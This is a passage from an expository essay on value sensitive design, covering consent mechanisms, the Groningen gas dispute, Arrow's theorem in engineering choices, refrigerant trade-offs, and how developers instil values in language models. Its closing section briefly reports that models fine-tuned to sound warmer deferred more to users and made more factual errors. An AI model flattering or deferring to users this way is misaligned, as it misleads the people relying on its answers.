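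User tests during this work led to the sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people stop paying attention when they face too many requests. In van de Poel's terms, the five original norms were appropriate responses to the value but not sufficient. The sixth also limits the others, because every additional explanation takes some of the user's attention.

Competence is harder to build in. The three mechanisms can inform a user and record a decision, but they don't check whether the person clicking on a red entry is a child or an adult. To verify competence, a browser would have to collect information about age or mental capacity, which is more sensitive than what most cookies collect.

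### Trust and honesty in Groningen

*A values-based approach to energy controversies* (Mouter, de Geest and Doorn, 2018) applied the values hierarchy to the public dispute over the Groningen gas field in the northeast of the Netherlands. The dispute involved many values and many parties, whereas the cookie project had one value and one team that wanted to support it. The gas field earned the Dutch state €265 billion between 1963 and 2013, but extraction also caused earthquakes. A magnitude 3.6 earthquake struck the village of Huizinge in August 2012 and led to more than 8,300 damage claims. The Dutch Safety Board later found that residents' safety had played no part in decisions about extraction until 2013.

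The researchers drew up a starting list of 25 values from ten academic papers. They then looked for values, norms and design requirements in 299 newspaper articles and three parliamentary debates, and interviewed nine people, including a resident and an employee of the gas company. They worked from the values people named down to design requirements, and from the measures people demanded up to values.

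Newspapers mentioned values more often than norms (326 times against 127), while politicians mentioned norms far more often than values (219 against 50). Safety, trust and honesty were among the most common values in both. The researchers sorted the norms and requirements into 64 categories. More than 40 of these concerned safety, mostly through limits on production and the repair or strengthening of buildings, but the researchers found almost no norms or requirements for trust and honesty.

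Even the hierarchy for safety had a gap in the middle, because people argued for years about production levels and repairs without saying how much risk was acceptable. In 2015, a committee finally proposed limits on a person's yearly risk of death: 1 in 100,000 for new buildings and 1 in 10,000 for existing ones. Mouter and colleagues think that using the hierarchy earlier might have prompted this discussion sooner. The limits also show how a number can contain a judgement, since they allow people in existing buildings to run ten times the risk.

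The one prominent attempt to restore trust went badly. The government set up a consultation body, the Dialogue Table, with officials, residents, companies and campaign groups. It barred members from telling outsiders what positions people had taken. The rule was an appropriate way to help members trust one another, but outsiders felt excluded and became distrustful themselves. Mouter and colleagues suggest that public meetings with interim results might have helped.

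Safety became policy because it concerns physical events, such as collapsing walls, which engineers can count and partly prevent. Trust and honesty did not become policy, as both are harder to regulate. Trust is an attitude that people adopt for their own reasons. A government can give residents better grounds for trusting it, but no regulation can require them to trust it. Honesty depends on whether people say what they believe. A rule can make a gas company publish its measurements, and an inspector can check that it does, but the company can still pick accurate figures that mislead.

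The difficulty may be smaller than it appears in the study. Residents doubted the minister's honesty because the minister and the company said that safety came first while production stayed high. A lower limit on production would have made the statement true, but a coder would naturally classify that limit under safety rather than honesty. Similarly, clear rules on compensation might have restored residents' trust. Working upwards, the researchers did find demands for clarity, a value missing from the academic papers, but they could also have counted clarity as a way of specifying trust. The two coders agreed less on values than on norms, which suggests that value labels leave room for interpretation.

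Privacy also looks vague, but specialists have made progress with it. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* cites work by Hoepman, who turned privacy into general design strategies, and by Colesky and colleagues, who divided these into smaller tactics for complying with European data protection law. Nobody in Groningen made a comparable effort for trust. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) accepts that some values may never become design characteristics. The most likely examples are values that depend on how other people feel or what they sincerely believe. Designers can specify the conditions that usually support such a value, but then have to ask people whether it worked.

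### Meeting every requirement and missing the value

The method's main weakness is that a product can meet every requirement and still fail to respect the value behind them, even when that value is easy to specify. *Social3Source* (2026), a proposal for socially responsible open-source software, gives the example of a program that supports many languages but doesn't let the people who need another language activate it. If the language menu is in English, for instance, a tester can mark the requirement as met even though a Somali speaker who can't read English is unable to switch to Somali.

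Sometimes the requirements cover only the part of a value that is easy to measure. Computer scientists test programs with fairness metrics, such as whether a lender's software approves equal shares of men and women. Van de Poel objects that these metrics ignore important parts of fairness, including fair procedure. Software could approve equal shares of men and women but give rejected applicants no explanation or way to appeal. Voting computers had a similar problem in the Netherlands, where a judge banned the existing models in 2007. They could not guarantee a secret ballot, and nobody could check the count independently. Even if such a machine counted every vote correctly, the losing side would have no good reason to accept the result.

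A more precise requirement can still leave out part of the value it is meant to express. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a way to turn values into checkable specifications, using a medical sensor network as its case. It breaks goals down into tasks with preconditions and formally defines each goal that expresses a value, such as consent to the use of a patient's vital signs. Software can then verify that consent is on file before it acts, but it can't verify that the patient understood the form. The most rigorous part of the specification may therefore cover agreement but not comprehension.

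Engineers divide requirements among components, but whether a value is realised depends on the whole system, as someone pointed out in the discussion after van de Poel's lecture. A system can therefore fail even when each component meets its requirements. For example, each page of a benefits website may be easy to read, but applicants may still give up because there are forty pages.

In *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (June 2026), Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues look for the cause in how software engineers and value researchers divide the work. Engineers use quality models, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 25010, which lists properties like security and safety. Herrmann and colleagues point out that these properties support values but are not values themselves. For example, one reason to want security is that it supports privacy. The standard sets out how a system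 should behave, but not always why people want that behaviour.

This makes it hard to notice when a quality stops serving its purpose. A team that simplifies an interface to make it accessible may remove information that some disabled users depend on. The usability score goes up, but the quality model doesn't link that score to the people who can no longer use the program.

Value sensitive design has the opposite problem, according to Herrmann and colleagues. It is good at finding out what stakeholders value, but lacks concrete mechanisms for turning this into properties of a system, and offers little help once the product is in use. They propose that software projects should

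1. capture the different values of cultures, organisations and individuals,
2. represent each value explicitly, so that people can trace it to design decisions and outcomes,
3. help stakeholders negotiate trade-offs,
4. judge a system by how it realises values in its behaviour, and
5. keep adapting it as those values change.

The paper's diagnosis of quality models is convincing, but its criticism of value sensitive design is too strong. The cookie researchers did turn consent into working mechanisms, and the paper doesn't consider the values hierarchy, which already links each requirement to a value. That link shows why somebody wanted a feature, but not whether the feature did any good. The fourth proposal adds a check for this, and Herrmann and colleagues want the affected people to take part in it. They have yet to try their proposals on a real system.

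Van de Poel also recommends testing prototypes, both as the designers intended them to be used and in unexpected ways. To prepare, a team could note beside each requirement one way a product could meet it without serving the value. Beside "supports Somali", the team might write "but users can't find the setting", then watch some Somali speakers try to find it. This won't reveal every failure, but it takes little effort. Developers of trained AI models need such tests even more, since they can't build a requirement into the model line by line.

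### When values change

A specification that passes all these tests can still go out of date. *Design for value change* (Van de Poel, 2018) criticised value sensitive design for paying little attention to how values change while people use a technology, and proposed a classification of such changes. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) describes the five kinds of change in that classification, with examples.

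| What changes | Example | What designers have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a core value for energy technology | Add a value and everything below it |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Noise from wind turbines turned out to affect neighbours' health | Add health to the values for turbines |
| The priority of values changes | Car designers came to give more weight to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists | Reconsider earlier trade-offs |
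| The meaning of a value changes | People felt that Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, invaded their privacy even when it wasn't recording | Replace the conception, then the norms and requirements |
| The specification changes | The EU outlawed battery cages | Write new norms or requirements for the same value |

The Google Glass example is especially awkward for designers because a team could have met every requirement under any of the three conceptions of privacy in the health app example and still made the person across the dinner table uncomfortable. Those conceptions all concern information, and no information went anywhere. The person had lost privacy in a *space*, which is an older meaning of the word.

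The categories are less separate than the table suggests. Van Der Weij and colleagues note that the change in car design could also count as a new specification of safety, one that includes people outside the car. They describe the end of battery cages as a change of specification that doesn't necessarily change how people understand or rank animal welfare. That may be so, but voters may also have come to care more about hens relative to the price of eggs. The difference matters to egg farmers, who can comply with the new rules and expect them to last if only the specification changed. If the public's priorities are shifting, farmers should expect stricter rules later and might not want to invest in another kind of cage.

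New materials can also make a specification obsolete even when the value stays the same. In Van de Poel's example, the requirements for a safe ship's hull are quite different for steel than for plastic or composites.

Designers can try to anticipate changes by writing scenarios or by testing a technology on a small scale before releasing it widely, and they can keep monitoring it in use. One tool, ValueMonitor, traces values in texts about a technology even if the texts don't name them. But some changes come from experiences that nobody has had yet, so Van Der Weij and colleagues also recommend designs that cope with surprises. People can alter an adaptable product, such as an app with settings. A product that is flexible in use lets people do different things with it without altering it, like a thermostat that residents can turn down by hand if they start to care more about saving energy.

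They also recommend value robustness, which means that a design remains good enough if people later rank, understand or specify its values differently. A team writes down several sets of values that people might come to hold and picks the option with the best average score across them. But a health app that does very well under secrecy and control and terribly under contextual integrity could have a higher average than an app that is acceptable under all three. A team that wants its design to survive a change of values should therefore also check each option's worst score.

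## Choosing between designs when values conflict

A team can specify every value carefully and still find that no single design is best for all of them. The designer of a car seat belt, for example, might value both safety and the driver's freedom not to wear it. A traditional belt leaves the decision to the driver, and some drivers forget it or find it unpleasant. An automatic belt prevents the car from starting until the driver has buckled up, and a third kind makes an irritating noise until then. The automatic belt is the safest, the traditional belt leaves the most freedom, and the noisy belt falls between them on both values.

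### What counts as a value conflict

Van de Poel defines a value conflict by three conditions.

1. Someone has to choose between at least two options, and at least two values are relevant to the choice.
2. At least two of these values favour different options.
3. No value trumps all the others. One value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other, however large.

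If one seat belt were best on every value, the designer could choose it. If safety always took priority over freedom, the designer could rank the belts by safety and consider freedom only to break ties. But hardly anyone believes that safety takes priority over everything else, since that would rule out driving.

A moral dilemma is a harder situation, which Bernard Williams describes as one where a person ought to do each of two things but can't do both. The seat belt designer doesn't necessarily face one. Freedom is a reason to choose the traditional belt, but that doesn't mean the designer ought to choose it, because what someone ought to do depends on all the relevant considerations together. It also isn't obvious that designers must always choose whatever produces the most value. A conflict becomes a dilemma when the values impose obligations that no available design can meet together.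 A maker of incubators would face a dilemma if every alarm loud enough to alert the nurses also damaged the babies' hearing.

Conflicts between values also differ from disagreements between people. Van de Poel gives the example of making a car lighter, which saves energy but makes it harder to include safety features such as airbags. A designer who cares about both safety and sustainability would face this conflict even if everyone agreed with her about how much each matters.

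### Arrow's theorem with values as voters

An obvious way to resolve a conflict is to rank the designs by each value and combine the rankings. Suppose a housing association wants an alarm for older tenants who live alone. It can install a camera that recognises falls, an emergency cord, or a wristband that senses falls.

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Wristband | Camera | Cord | The wristband works in every room, the camera in only one, and a tenant who falls may not reach the cord |
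| Privacy | Cord | Wristband | Camera | The cord records nothing, the wristband records movements and the camera records pictures |
| Ease of use | Camera | Cord | Wristband | The camera asks nothing of the tenant, the cord needs a pull and the wristband needs charging |

Safety and ease of use favour the camera over the cord. Privacy and ease of use favour the cord over the wristband. But safety and privacy favour the wristband over the camera, so in a majority vote among the values, each design loses to one of the others. Panchal uses the same pattern of rankings in *Group Decision Making* to teach engineering students about voting.

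Majority voting isn't the only method with such problems. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining people's preferences into one ranking. He called it the "general possibility" theorem, but others call it an impossibility theorem (*Arrow's Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014). The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that it applies equally to engineering design, with values or other criteria taking the place of voters. *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013) rewords Arrow's conditions for engineering design. When three or more designs are ranked on two or more values, no procedure for combining the rankings can meet all of the following conditions.

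- It works whatever order each value puts the designs in.
- It gives a complete overall ranking, with no circles.
- If every value favours one design over another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two designs depends only on how those two perform, whatever other designs are on the shortlist.
- No single value determines the overall ranking by itself.

Majority voting can produce cycles, in which design A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A team can avoid them by always following the safety ranking, but then safety alone determines the result. The team could instead use the Borda count, which gives each design points for its position in each ranking, but then the order of the top two designs can depend on which others are on the shortlist.

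Jacobs and colleagues illustrate the last problem with three designs for a production process. They score each design twice on four equally important criteria, first with grades from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent), then by rank, with 3 points for the best design, 2 for the next and 1 for the worst.

| Criterion | A (grade) | B (grade) | C (grade) | A (rank points) | B (rank points) | C (rank points) |
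|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Safety | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Controllability | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Revenue | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

Design A wins with grades, but design B wins with rank points. Jacobs and colleagues explain that a five-point scale has room for two more designs, so designs outside the table can affect the order of A and B. A simpler explanation is that rank points hide the size of the gap between B's inadequate safety and A's excellent safety. A safety engineer would probably trust the grades more. But the step from "weak" to "satisfactory" may not be as large as the step from "good" to "excellent", so even the total of the grades has no clear meaning.

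Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, show that the charts engineers use to compare designs in pairs give the same results as the Borda count. With this method, the ranking of two designs can depend on which others are on the list. They accept that this is devastating in theory, but doubt that it is in practice. Their doubt is reasonable if a team has a settled shortlist, but less so if a manager can add a hopeless design to help a favourite win.

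Others have questioned whether the theorem applies to design. Voters count equally, whereas some values matter more than others, but a team can fix this by counting an important value several times. Some rankings of the seat belts are also impossible, since nobody would rank the traditional belt as the safest, but a general method has to work for other products too. The condition about unanimous values has a more serious exception. People might want a car to look robust only if it is safe, because otherwise its appearance would mislead them. A car that is slightly safer and looks much sturdier than another, but is still unsafe, may be the worse design even though it scores higher on both criteria.

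Jacobs and colleagues think some participants in this debate were discussing different problems. George Hazelrigg's 1996 warning was mainly about combining the preferences of many customers. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson replied in 1999 that engineers combine criteria instead, and that Arrow's conditions are unreasonable for criteria. Franssen then defended applying the conditions to criteria too.

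The theorem rules out a method that works for every set of rankings, but a team may still find a good answer in a particular case. For instance, if one alarm were best on all three values, the housing association could simply choose it.

### What a team has to measure

Arrow assumed that only each voter's ranking of the options is known. A team that knows more than this can avoid his result, but what else it needs to know depends on the scales it uses.

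An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. An interval scale also has equal steps, like degrees Celsius. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so four kilograms is twice as much as two. To escape the theorem, the team has to compare amounts or levels of one value with those of another, even if it measures each value on an interval scale. Such comparisons are possible only if the values are commensurable.

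| Assumption | What the team must be able to say | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Level commensurability: all values share an ordinal scale | "This belt is worse for safety than that one is for freedom" | Comparing the designs' worst scores |
| Unit commensurability: all values have interval scales with a common unit | "One more point of safety makes up for two fewer points of freedom" | Adding weighted scores |
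| Ratio scales without negative scores, even if the values share no unit | "This belt is twice as safe as that one" | Multiplying scores |

In a weighted sum, the choice of unit can change which design scores highest. Suppose a team grades two cars out of 10 for safety and adds the litres of fuel each saves per 1,000 kilometres, compared with an older model. The heavy car gets 9 for safety and saves 3 litres, for a total of 12. The light car gets 7 and saves 4 litres, for a total of 11, so the heavy car wins. If the team instead counts the fuel saved per 10,000 kilometres, the savings become 30 and 40 litres. The totals are then 39 and 47, and the light car wins.

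The cars are the same, but the team has changed how much safety it would give up for fuel. One point of safety was worth a litre per 1,000 kilometres at first, and a tenth of that after the change. The team could restore the original result by dividing the weight for fuel by ten. A weight is an exchange rate between two units, so a team can't choose it sensibly by deciding only that safety is "more important". Adding 10 to both safety grades would raise both totals equally and leave the comparison unchanged, so a sum doesn't need scales with a true zero.

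Multiplying the scores avoids the problem with units. The heavy car scores 9 × 3 = 27 and the light car 7 × 4 = 28. With the other fuel unit they score 270 and 280, so the light car wins either way. Jacobs and colleagues include a weighted-product method among those that engineers use. But multiplying implies that doubling the fuel savings makes up for halving the safety, and it requires a safety scale with a meaningful zero, known as a ratio scale. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that ratio scales are feasible here, because the scores for a design that exists only on paper are judgements about what makes a design good.

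They also think it would be very exceptional for all the criteria in a real project to be comparable. Even ordinary technical criteria may be comparable only within limits. Faster production can make up for a slight loss of strength, for example, but it can't make up for a product that breaks. (Whether moral values are commensurable in principle is a question about value pluralism, which has its own literature.)

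### Looking for the best design

Three methods aim to find the best design, and each one assumes some way of comparing different values.

*Cost–benefit analysis* expresses every gain and loss in money. If money measures value on a ratio scale, a team can add up the figures and compare designs with very different effects. But the team needs a price for each value, which can be hard to find.

After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Dutch province of Zeeland in 1953, the government's Delta plan included closing off the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal estuary. The economist Jan Tinbergen analysed the plan's costs and benefits in 1959. He put no price on safety, so one could read the net cost as what the country should be willing to pay for it. Because the analysis left out ecology, it was no help in deciding how much nature to give up for safety when environmentalists and fishermen later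 opposed the closure.

Economists can ask people what they would pay to keep a piece of nature, a method called contingent valuation. But people usually name a lower sum than they would want as compensation for giving it up, so the answer depends on whether researchers treat the public as buyers or as owners. Counting what people will pay also tends to favour the wishes of the rich, because an extra €100 means less to someone with €10,100 than to someone with €100.

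The result may also depend on technical choices. Analysts usually discount future benefits because people can invest money they have today. Preventing €1 million of flood damage in fifty years is worth about €372,000 now at a discount rate of 2% a year, but about €87,000 at 5%. The ranking of projects can also depend on whether analysts compare net benefit or benefit per euro spent. A project that costs €100 million and brings €120 million in benefits has a larger net benefit than one that costs €10 million and brings €15 million, but the smaller project brings more benefit per euro.

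In *direct trade-offs*, the team decides how much of one value would make up for a loss in another without expressing either in money, as in the weighted sum for the cars. With refrigerants, the team might ask how large a cut in the contribution to global warming would justify a given increase in flammability. This method requires unit commensurability.

A fixed exchange rate can lead to absurd choices. In the original units, a third car that scores 2 for safety and saves 12 litres would total 14 and beat both the others, although few people would want to ride in it. Designers can reduce this problem by letting the rate change, so that each lost point of safety counts for more as the car becomes more dangerous.

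Some trade-offs seem wrong at any rate of exchange. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that refusing to trade a friendship for money is part of valuing friendship. Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade like this protected or sacred. One explanation is that such values carry a moral obligation to secure a minimum, so people may refuse any trade that goes below it but accept trades above it. On this view, a carmaker may give up a little safety in a very safe car to save fuel, but may not sell an unsafe car, however little fuel it uses.

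Under *maximin*, the designer finds each design's worst score and chooses the design whose worst score is highest. The traditional belt probably does worst on safety and the automatic belt on freedom, so the designer has to judge which failing is more serious. The designer then compares the winner with the noisy belt in the same way. This method needs only level commensurability, and it protects against a serious failure on any value. But these judgements are difficult, and more designs require more of them.

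Maximin can also rule out an obvious improvement. Suppose a belt scores 30 for safety and 40 for freedom, on a 100-point scale that means the same for both values. A new version scores 29 for safety and 90 for freedom. Maximin ranks the old belt higher because its lowest score is 30 and the new version's is 29, however much freedom the new version offers.

### Looking for an acceptable design

A team that can't compare values with one another can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. It excludes unacceptable designs if the team chooses the minimums well, but it doesn't always settle the choice, because several designs may pass, or none.

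The ban on CFCs in the 1990s forced refrigerator manufacturers to replace the refrigerant CFC 12. They wanted a replacement that was safe, healthy and environmentally sustainable, which they took to mean that it shouldn't burn, poison people or do much damage to the ozone layer and the climate. Chemists can make refrigerants by replacing hydrogen atoms in a hydrocarbon with chlorine or fluorine. A refrigerant with more hydrogen breaks down sooner in the atmosphere but burns more easily, so safety conflicted with sustainability.

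In 1987 the engineers Mark McLinden and David Didion drew a diagram of these refrigerants and left blank the area they considered acceptable. This set a threshold for each value. For the environment, for example, a refrigerant needed at least one hydrogen atom. Of the main candidates for household refrigerators, only HFC134a met all the thresholds, and the industry initially preferred it.

The thresholds for toxicity and flammability came from the safety code of ASHRAE, the American society for heating and refrigeration engineers. In this code, class A means lower toxicity and class B means higher toxicity (ASHRAE, *Update on New Refrigerants Designations and Safety Classifications*, 2025). Van de Poel's account of the case reverses the two letters, so a reader relying on it could mistake ammonia, which is in class B for its toxicity, for one of the safer choices.

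Thresholds from an official code are less arbitrary than ones a team invents, but they still rest on judgements that can change. ASHRAE's *Proposed Addendum aa to Standard 34-2022, Designation and Safety Classification of Refrigerants* (2024) would lower the minimum occupational exposure limit for class A refrigerants from 400 to 150 parts per million and add tests for short-term harm. A refrigerant with a limit of 200 could then move from class B to class A even though its toxicity hadn't changed.

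Like maximin, thresholds can exclude a design that is better overall. A team using thresholds will reject a refrigerant that is slightly too flammable, even if it would do far less damage to the climate than the ones that pass. Environmental groups made a related complaint that requiring one hydrogen atom was too lenient, because it let through HFC134a, a refrigerant with a much greater warming effect than the flammable alternatives. Heinen & Hopman's *Choosing natural refrigerants*, a supplier's guide, gives HFC134a's global warming potential as 1,430, which means that a kilogram contributes as much to warming as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

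The industry eventually resolved much of this conflict through *respecification*, or changing what a value requires in a particular setting. Greenpeace persuaded a manufacturer in the former East Germany to build a refrigerator with a flammable refrigerant, and the German certification body TÜV approved it as safe. Other European manufacturers followed, redefining safety as a low risk of the whole refrigerator exploding rather than a refrigerant that does not burn. They found they could meet this requirement with flammable refrigerants such as propane and isobutane.

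According to the *Supporting Information to "Finding non-fluorinated alternatives to fluorinated gases used as refrigerants"*, manufacturers have used isobutane widely in household refrigerators since 1993, and its use there can be considered safe. Its global warming potential is 0.006. The new requirement also seems closer to what people want from safety, since a family cares whether the refrigerator will explode, not whether the gas would burn in a laboratory. This doesn't show that isobutane is safe everywhere, and aviation rules still forbid flammable refrigerants in aeroplanes.

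Respecification needs no common scale, and it can satisfy both values. The danger is that a team may weaken the definition of a value until the conflict disappears. In the seat belt example, the designer might argue, fairly convincingly, that freedom means being able to make considered choices. A warning noise then does little harm to freedom, because it reminds drivers of a choice they may have forgotten to make. The designer could go further and say that the automatic belt also respects freedom, because responsible drivers would support a law requiring it. That may be true of drivers who do support such a law, but the others would still be unable to start their cars without wearing the belt.

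A team can also try *innovation*, which means looking for a new design. Values often conflict only because of what is technically possible at the time. In the Eastern Scheldt dispute, the government's plan to close the estuary would have given the most protection against floods but destroyed the saltwater ecosystem. Environmentalists and fishermen wanted higher dikes around the estuary instead, which would have been best for nature but probably less safe. In June 1972 a group of students from Delft and Wageningen proposed a storm surge barrier that would normally stay open and close only when a flood threatened.

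The Netherlands built a barrier of this kind. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, a report on a lecture by van de Poel, says that it made Zeeland safe and kept the estuary salty. By van de Poel's own definition, though, the barrier didn't end the conflict, because full closure was still the best option for safety and higher dikes the best for ecology. The barrier did well enough on both that people had less reason to insist on either of the other options.

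Innovation works only if a better design is possible and the team has time to find it. It can also distract people from problems that technology can't solve, or create new choices that they would rather not have. Prenatal diagnosis, for instance, gives prospective parents information they may want, but some then face a decision about the pregnancy that earlier generations never had to make.

### Combining the methods

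Van de Poel suggests using several of these methods in order. The team first looks for clear and uncontroversial moral obligations and rejects any design that fails to meet them. It then tries to develop better designs, even if some existing ones have passed. If several designs remain, it chooses among them, usually by direct trade-offs. If none remain, the team considers whether it can reasonably respecify a value, or whether it should build the product at all.

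This order makes the trade-offs less troubling. Once every remaining car is acceptably safe, a designer can give up a little safety to save fuel without taking away anything the passengers have a right to. Van de Poel prefers direct trade-offs to cost–benefit analysis at this stage because they don't require a price for each value, and to maximin because its comparisons are so complicated. But the team still needs a common unit, and meeting the minimums doesn't provide one. If the team can't agree on exchange rates between the values, it can at least try a range of them and see whether the same design comes out best each time.

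Before rejecting a design, a team should also check whether it violates the obligation itself or only one way of specifying it. In the refrigerant case, a team that made "the refrigerant must not burn" a minimum requirement would have rejected isobutane at the start. HFC134a would have been the only design left, and the team might have thought the matter settled.

### When stakeholders disagree

So far we have assumed a single designer who takes all the relevant values into account. In most projects, stakeholders also disagree with one another. Van de Poel distinguishes disagreements about whether a value is relevant, how important it is compared with others, how best to understand it, and what it requires in the project. People who disagree about a car's sustainability may be arguing about any of these. If one person means low fuel consumption and another means recyclable parts, the team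 might be able to satisfy both. The team will have more difficulty if one of them thinks carmakers aren't responsible for sustainability at all.

Value sensitive design has a method for finding features that people can agree on. A *value flow* is a feature that most or all stakeholders want because it supports their values, and the team should usually include it. A *value dam* is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose because it conflicts with their values, and the team should avoid it. In the Eastern Scheldt, closing the estuary completely was a value dam because environmental groups opposed it, and leaving it without any barrier was another because Rijkswaterstaat, the government's water agency, opposed that. A barrier that could open and close was a value flow.

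The method gives minorities some protection, since a feature can be a value dam even if most people like it. But it can also protect prejudice, as when residents of a block of flats object to delivery riders using the lift, so the team still has to examine the reasons for an objection.

Stakeholders can also negotiate a compromise, in which each party gives up something without having to agree on which values matter most. However, powerful participants tend to do better in negotiations, and some of the people affected may be absent. A water agency and a fishing industry can send representatives, for example, but future generations can't. A compromise may therefore be morally unacceptable even if everyone who negotiated it is satisfied.

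A third possibility is for stakeholders to discuss their reasons and look for what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. People who hold different values, or rank them differently, may still support the same design requirements. Fishermen could support an open barrier because it protects their livelihood, and environmentalists because it protects wildlife.

Such an agreement differs from one between people who have never discussed their values. Bos-de Vos (2020), in *A framework for designing for divergent values*, warns that members of a design team may think they share goals when they are pursuing different ones. The hidden conflict can escalate quickly when someone leaves the project or a requirement changes. If the fishermen and environmentalists have explained their reasons, they can predict that a proposal to expand fishing in the estuary would divide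 them.

Discussion doesn't remove differences in power either, because some people have more time, expertise or confidence than others, and people who are absent still have no say. A team can reduce this danger by checking any agreement against the minimum obligations it would apply to its own designs, including obligations to people who took no part. If the agreed design doesn't meet them, the stakeholders' consent isn't a good enough reason to build it.

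## From a stated value to the behaviour of a trained model

The designers of the cookie sidebar wanted users to notice third-party cookies, so they wrote code that coloured those cookies red. Anyone who doubted that the browser met this requirement could check that code. A language model has no equivalent code to check for a requirement like this. It produces each word by calculating with billions of numbers, called weights, and it uses the same weights for a recipe, a tax question and a letter of condolence. Engineers use an automatic procedure to adjust the weights until the model's output comes closer to a set of examples or earns a better score, rather than choosing each weight themselves.

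Suppose a team requires that its assistant not flatter users. The team can enforce some requirements with ordinary software around the model, such as a filter that removes credit card numbers, but a filter can hardly distinguish flattery from deserved praise. The team therefore has to give the model examples, feedback or instructions, and then test whether it flatters users less.

Changes made this way also spread to behaviour nobody meant to alter. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned several models (trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples) to sound warmer. The models then deferred to users more and made more mistakes on factual questions, including medical ones, whereas friendlier wording in a browser's warning doesn't make its spelling checker worse.

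Developers pursue values through written documents, preference data, prompts and direct changes to a model's internal activity. They usually combine several of these.

### Written documents

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". Both documents can serve as value lists, although a reader has to extract the entries from the constitution. Researchers have divided it into 211 values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) kept only those that were concrete, had a clear opposite and could be tested in a single episode. After they removed duplicates, 66 remained.

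OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. The table pairs each value and its meaning, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), with the closest of the thirteen design values.

| Value in the Model Spec | What it asks of a model | Closest design value |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it | None |
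| Harm minimisation | Respect firm safety limits and consider foreseeable consequences | Human welfare |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, does and is unsure of | Trust, accountability |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act | Autonomy |
| Care | Attend to the people affected, follow social and professional norms, and do reliable work | Courtesy, human welfare |

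The first value has no counterpart because a browser follows its code and doesn't have to work out what its users meant. OpenAI calls this value the foundation of the other four. It comes with a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Privacy and freedom from bias are not among the five values, so any guidance on them has to come under a broader heading.

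OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style in the same update. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A value can cover more situations than a rule, but it leaves more for the model to work out.

A document affects a model only through training or prompts. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to criticise and compare responses, and developers train a model on the results. Other developers train models on invented texts about an AI that follows the document. In either case the model learns from particular examples, and several principles may fit the same example.

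Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are overdetermined, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. For example, if a user asks for help emptying a stranger's bank account, refusing prevents harm, respects the owner's choices and shows care. A model trained on this refusal could have learned any of these three values. An adult's question about how to fast for ten days for religious reasons would be a more useful example, because harm minimisation and human agency favour different answers.

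OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

### Preference data

Preference data consist of pairs of responses to the same request, with a mark for the better one. The judge may be a person or another AI model. In one common method, developers use the pairs to train a scoring model, which gives each response a number *r*. They choose the scores so that the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is as close as possible to

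1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If 70% of judges prefer A, the difference between the scores should be about 0.85. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses with high scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the same preferences, without a separate scoring model.

The marks record which response a judge preferred but not why. Suppose a user shares a poem, and one response praises it and mentions a weak line, while the other lists five faults. A judge who picks the first may care about kindness or honesty, or may like short answers. Training can reinforce anything that preferred responses tend to have in common, including features the judges never noticed.

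The scoring model also puts every consideration on one scale. A design team that adds weighted scores has to decide how much kindness makes up for a loss of honesty. With the scoring model, that trade-off results from thousands of separate choices, and nobody has to state or defend it.

The result also depends on who the judges are. When OpenAI researchers used this method on GPT-3 in 2022, they acknowledged that it aligned the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves.

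### A review of 94 alignment papers

Much of the research on this kind of training describes its aim as aligning AI with human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines 94 papers to find out what their authors meant by "values". Two people read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it. The table gives the main results for eight of the questions and how often the two readers agreed.

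| Question | Main result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe value? | 79% do not | 75% |
| Does it treat values as measurable? | 90% do | 89% |
| Does it treat values as preferences or as principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 86% |
| Are values static or can they change? | 53% static | 51% |
| Is the account of values thin (instrumental and calculating) or thick (set in a social context)? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 53% |
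| Does it say which people's values it means? | 91% do not | 80% |
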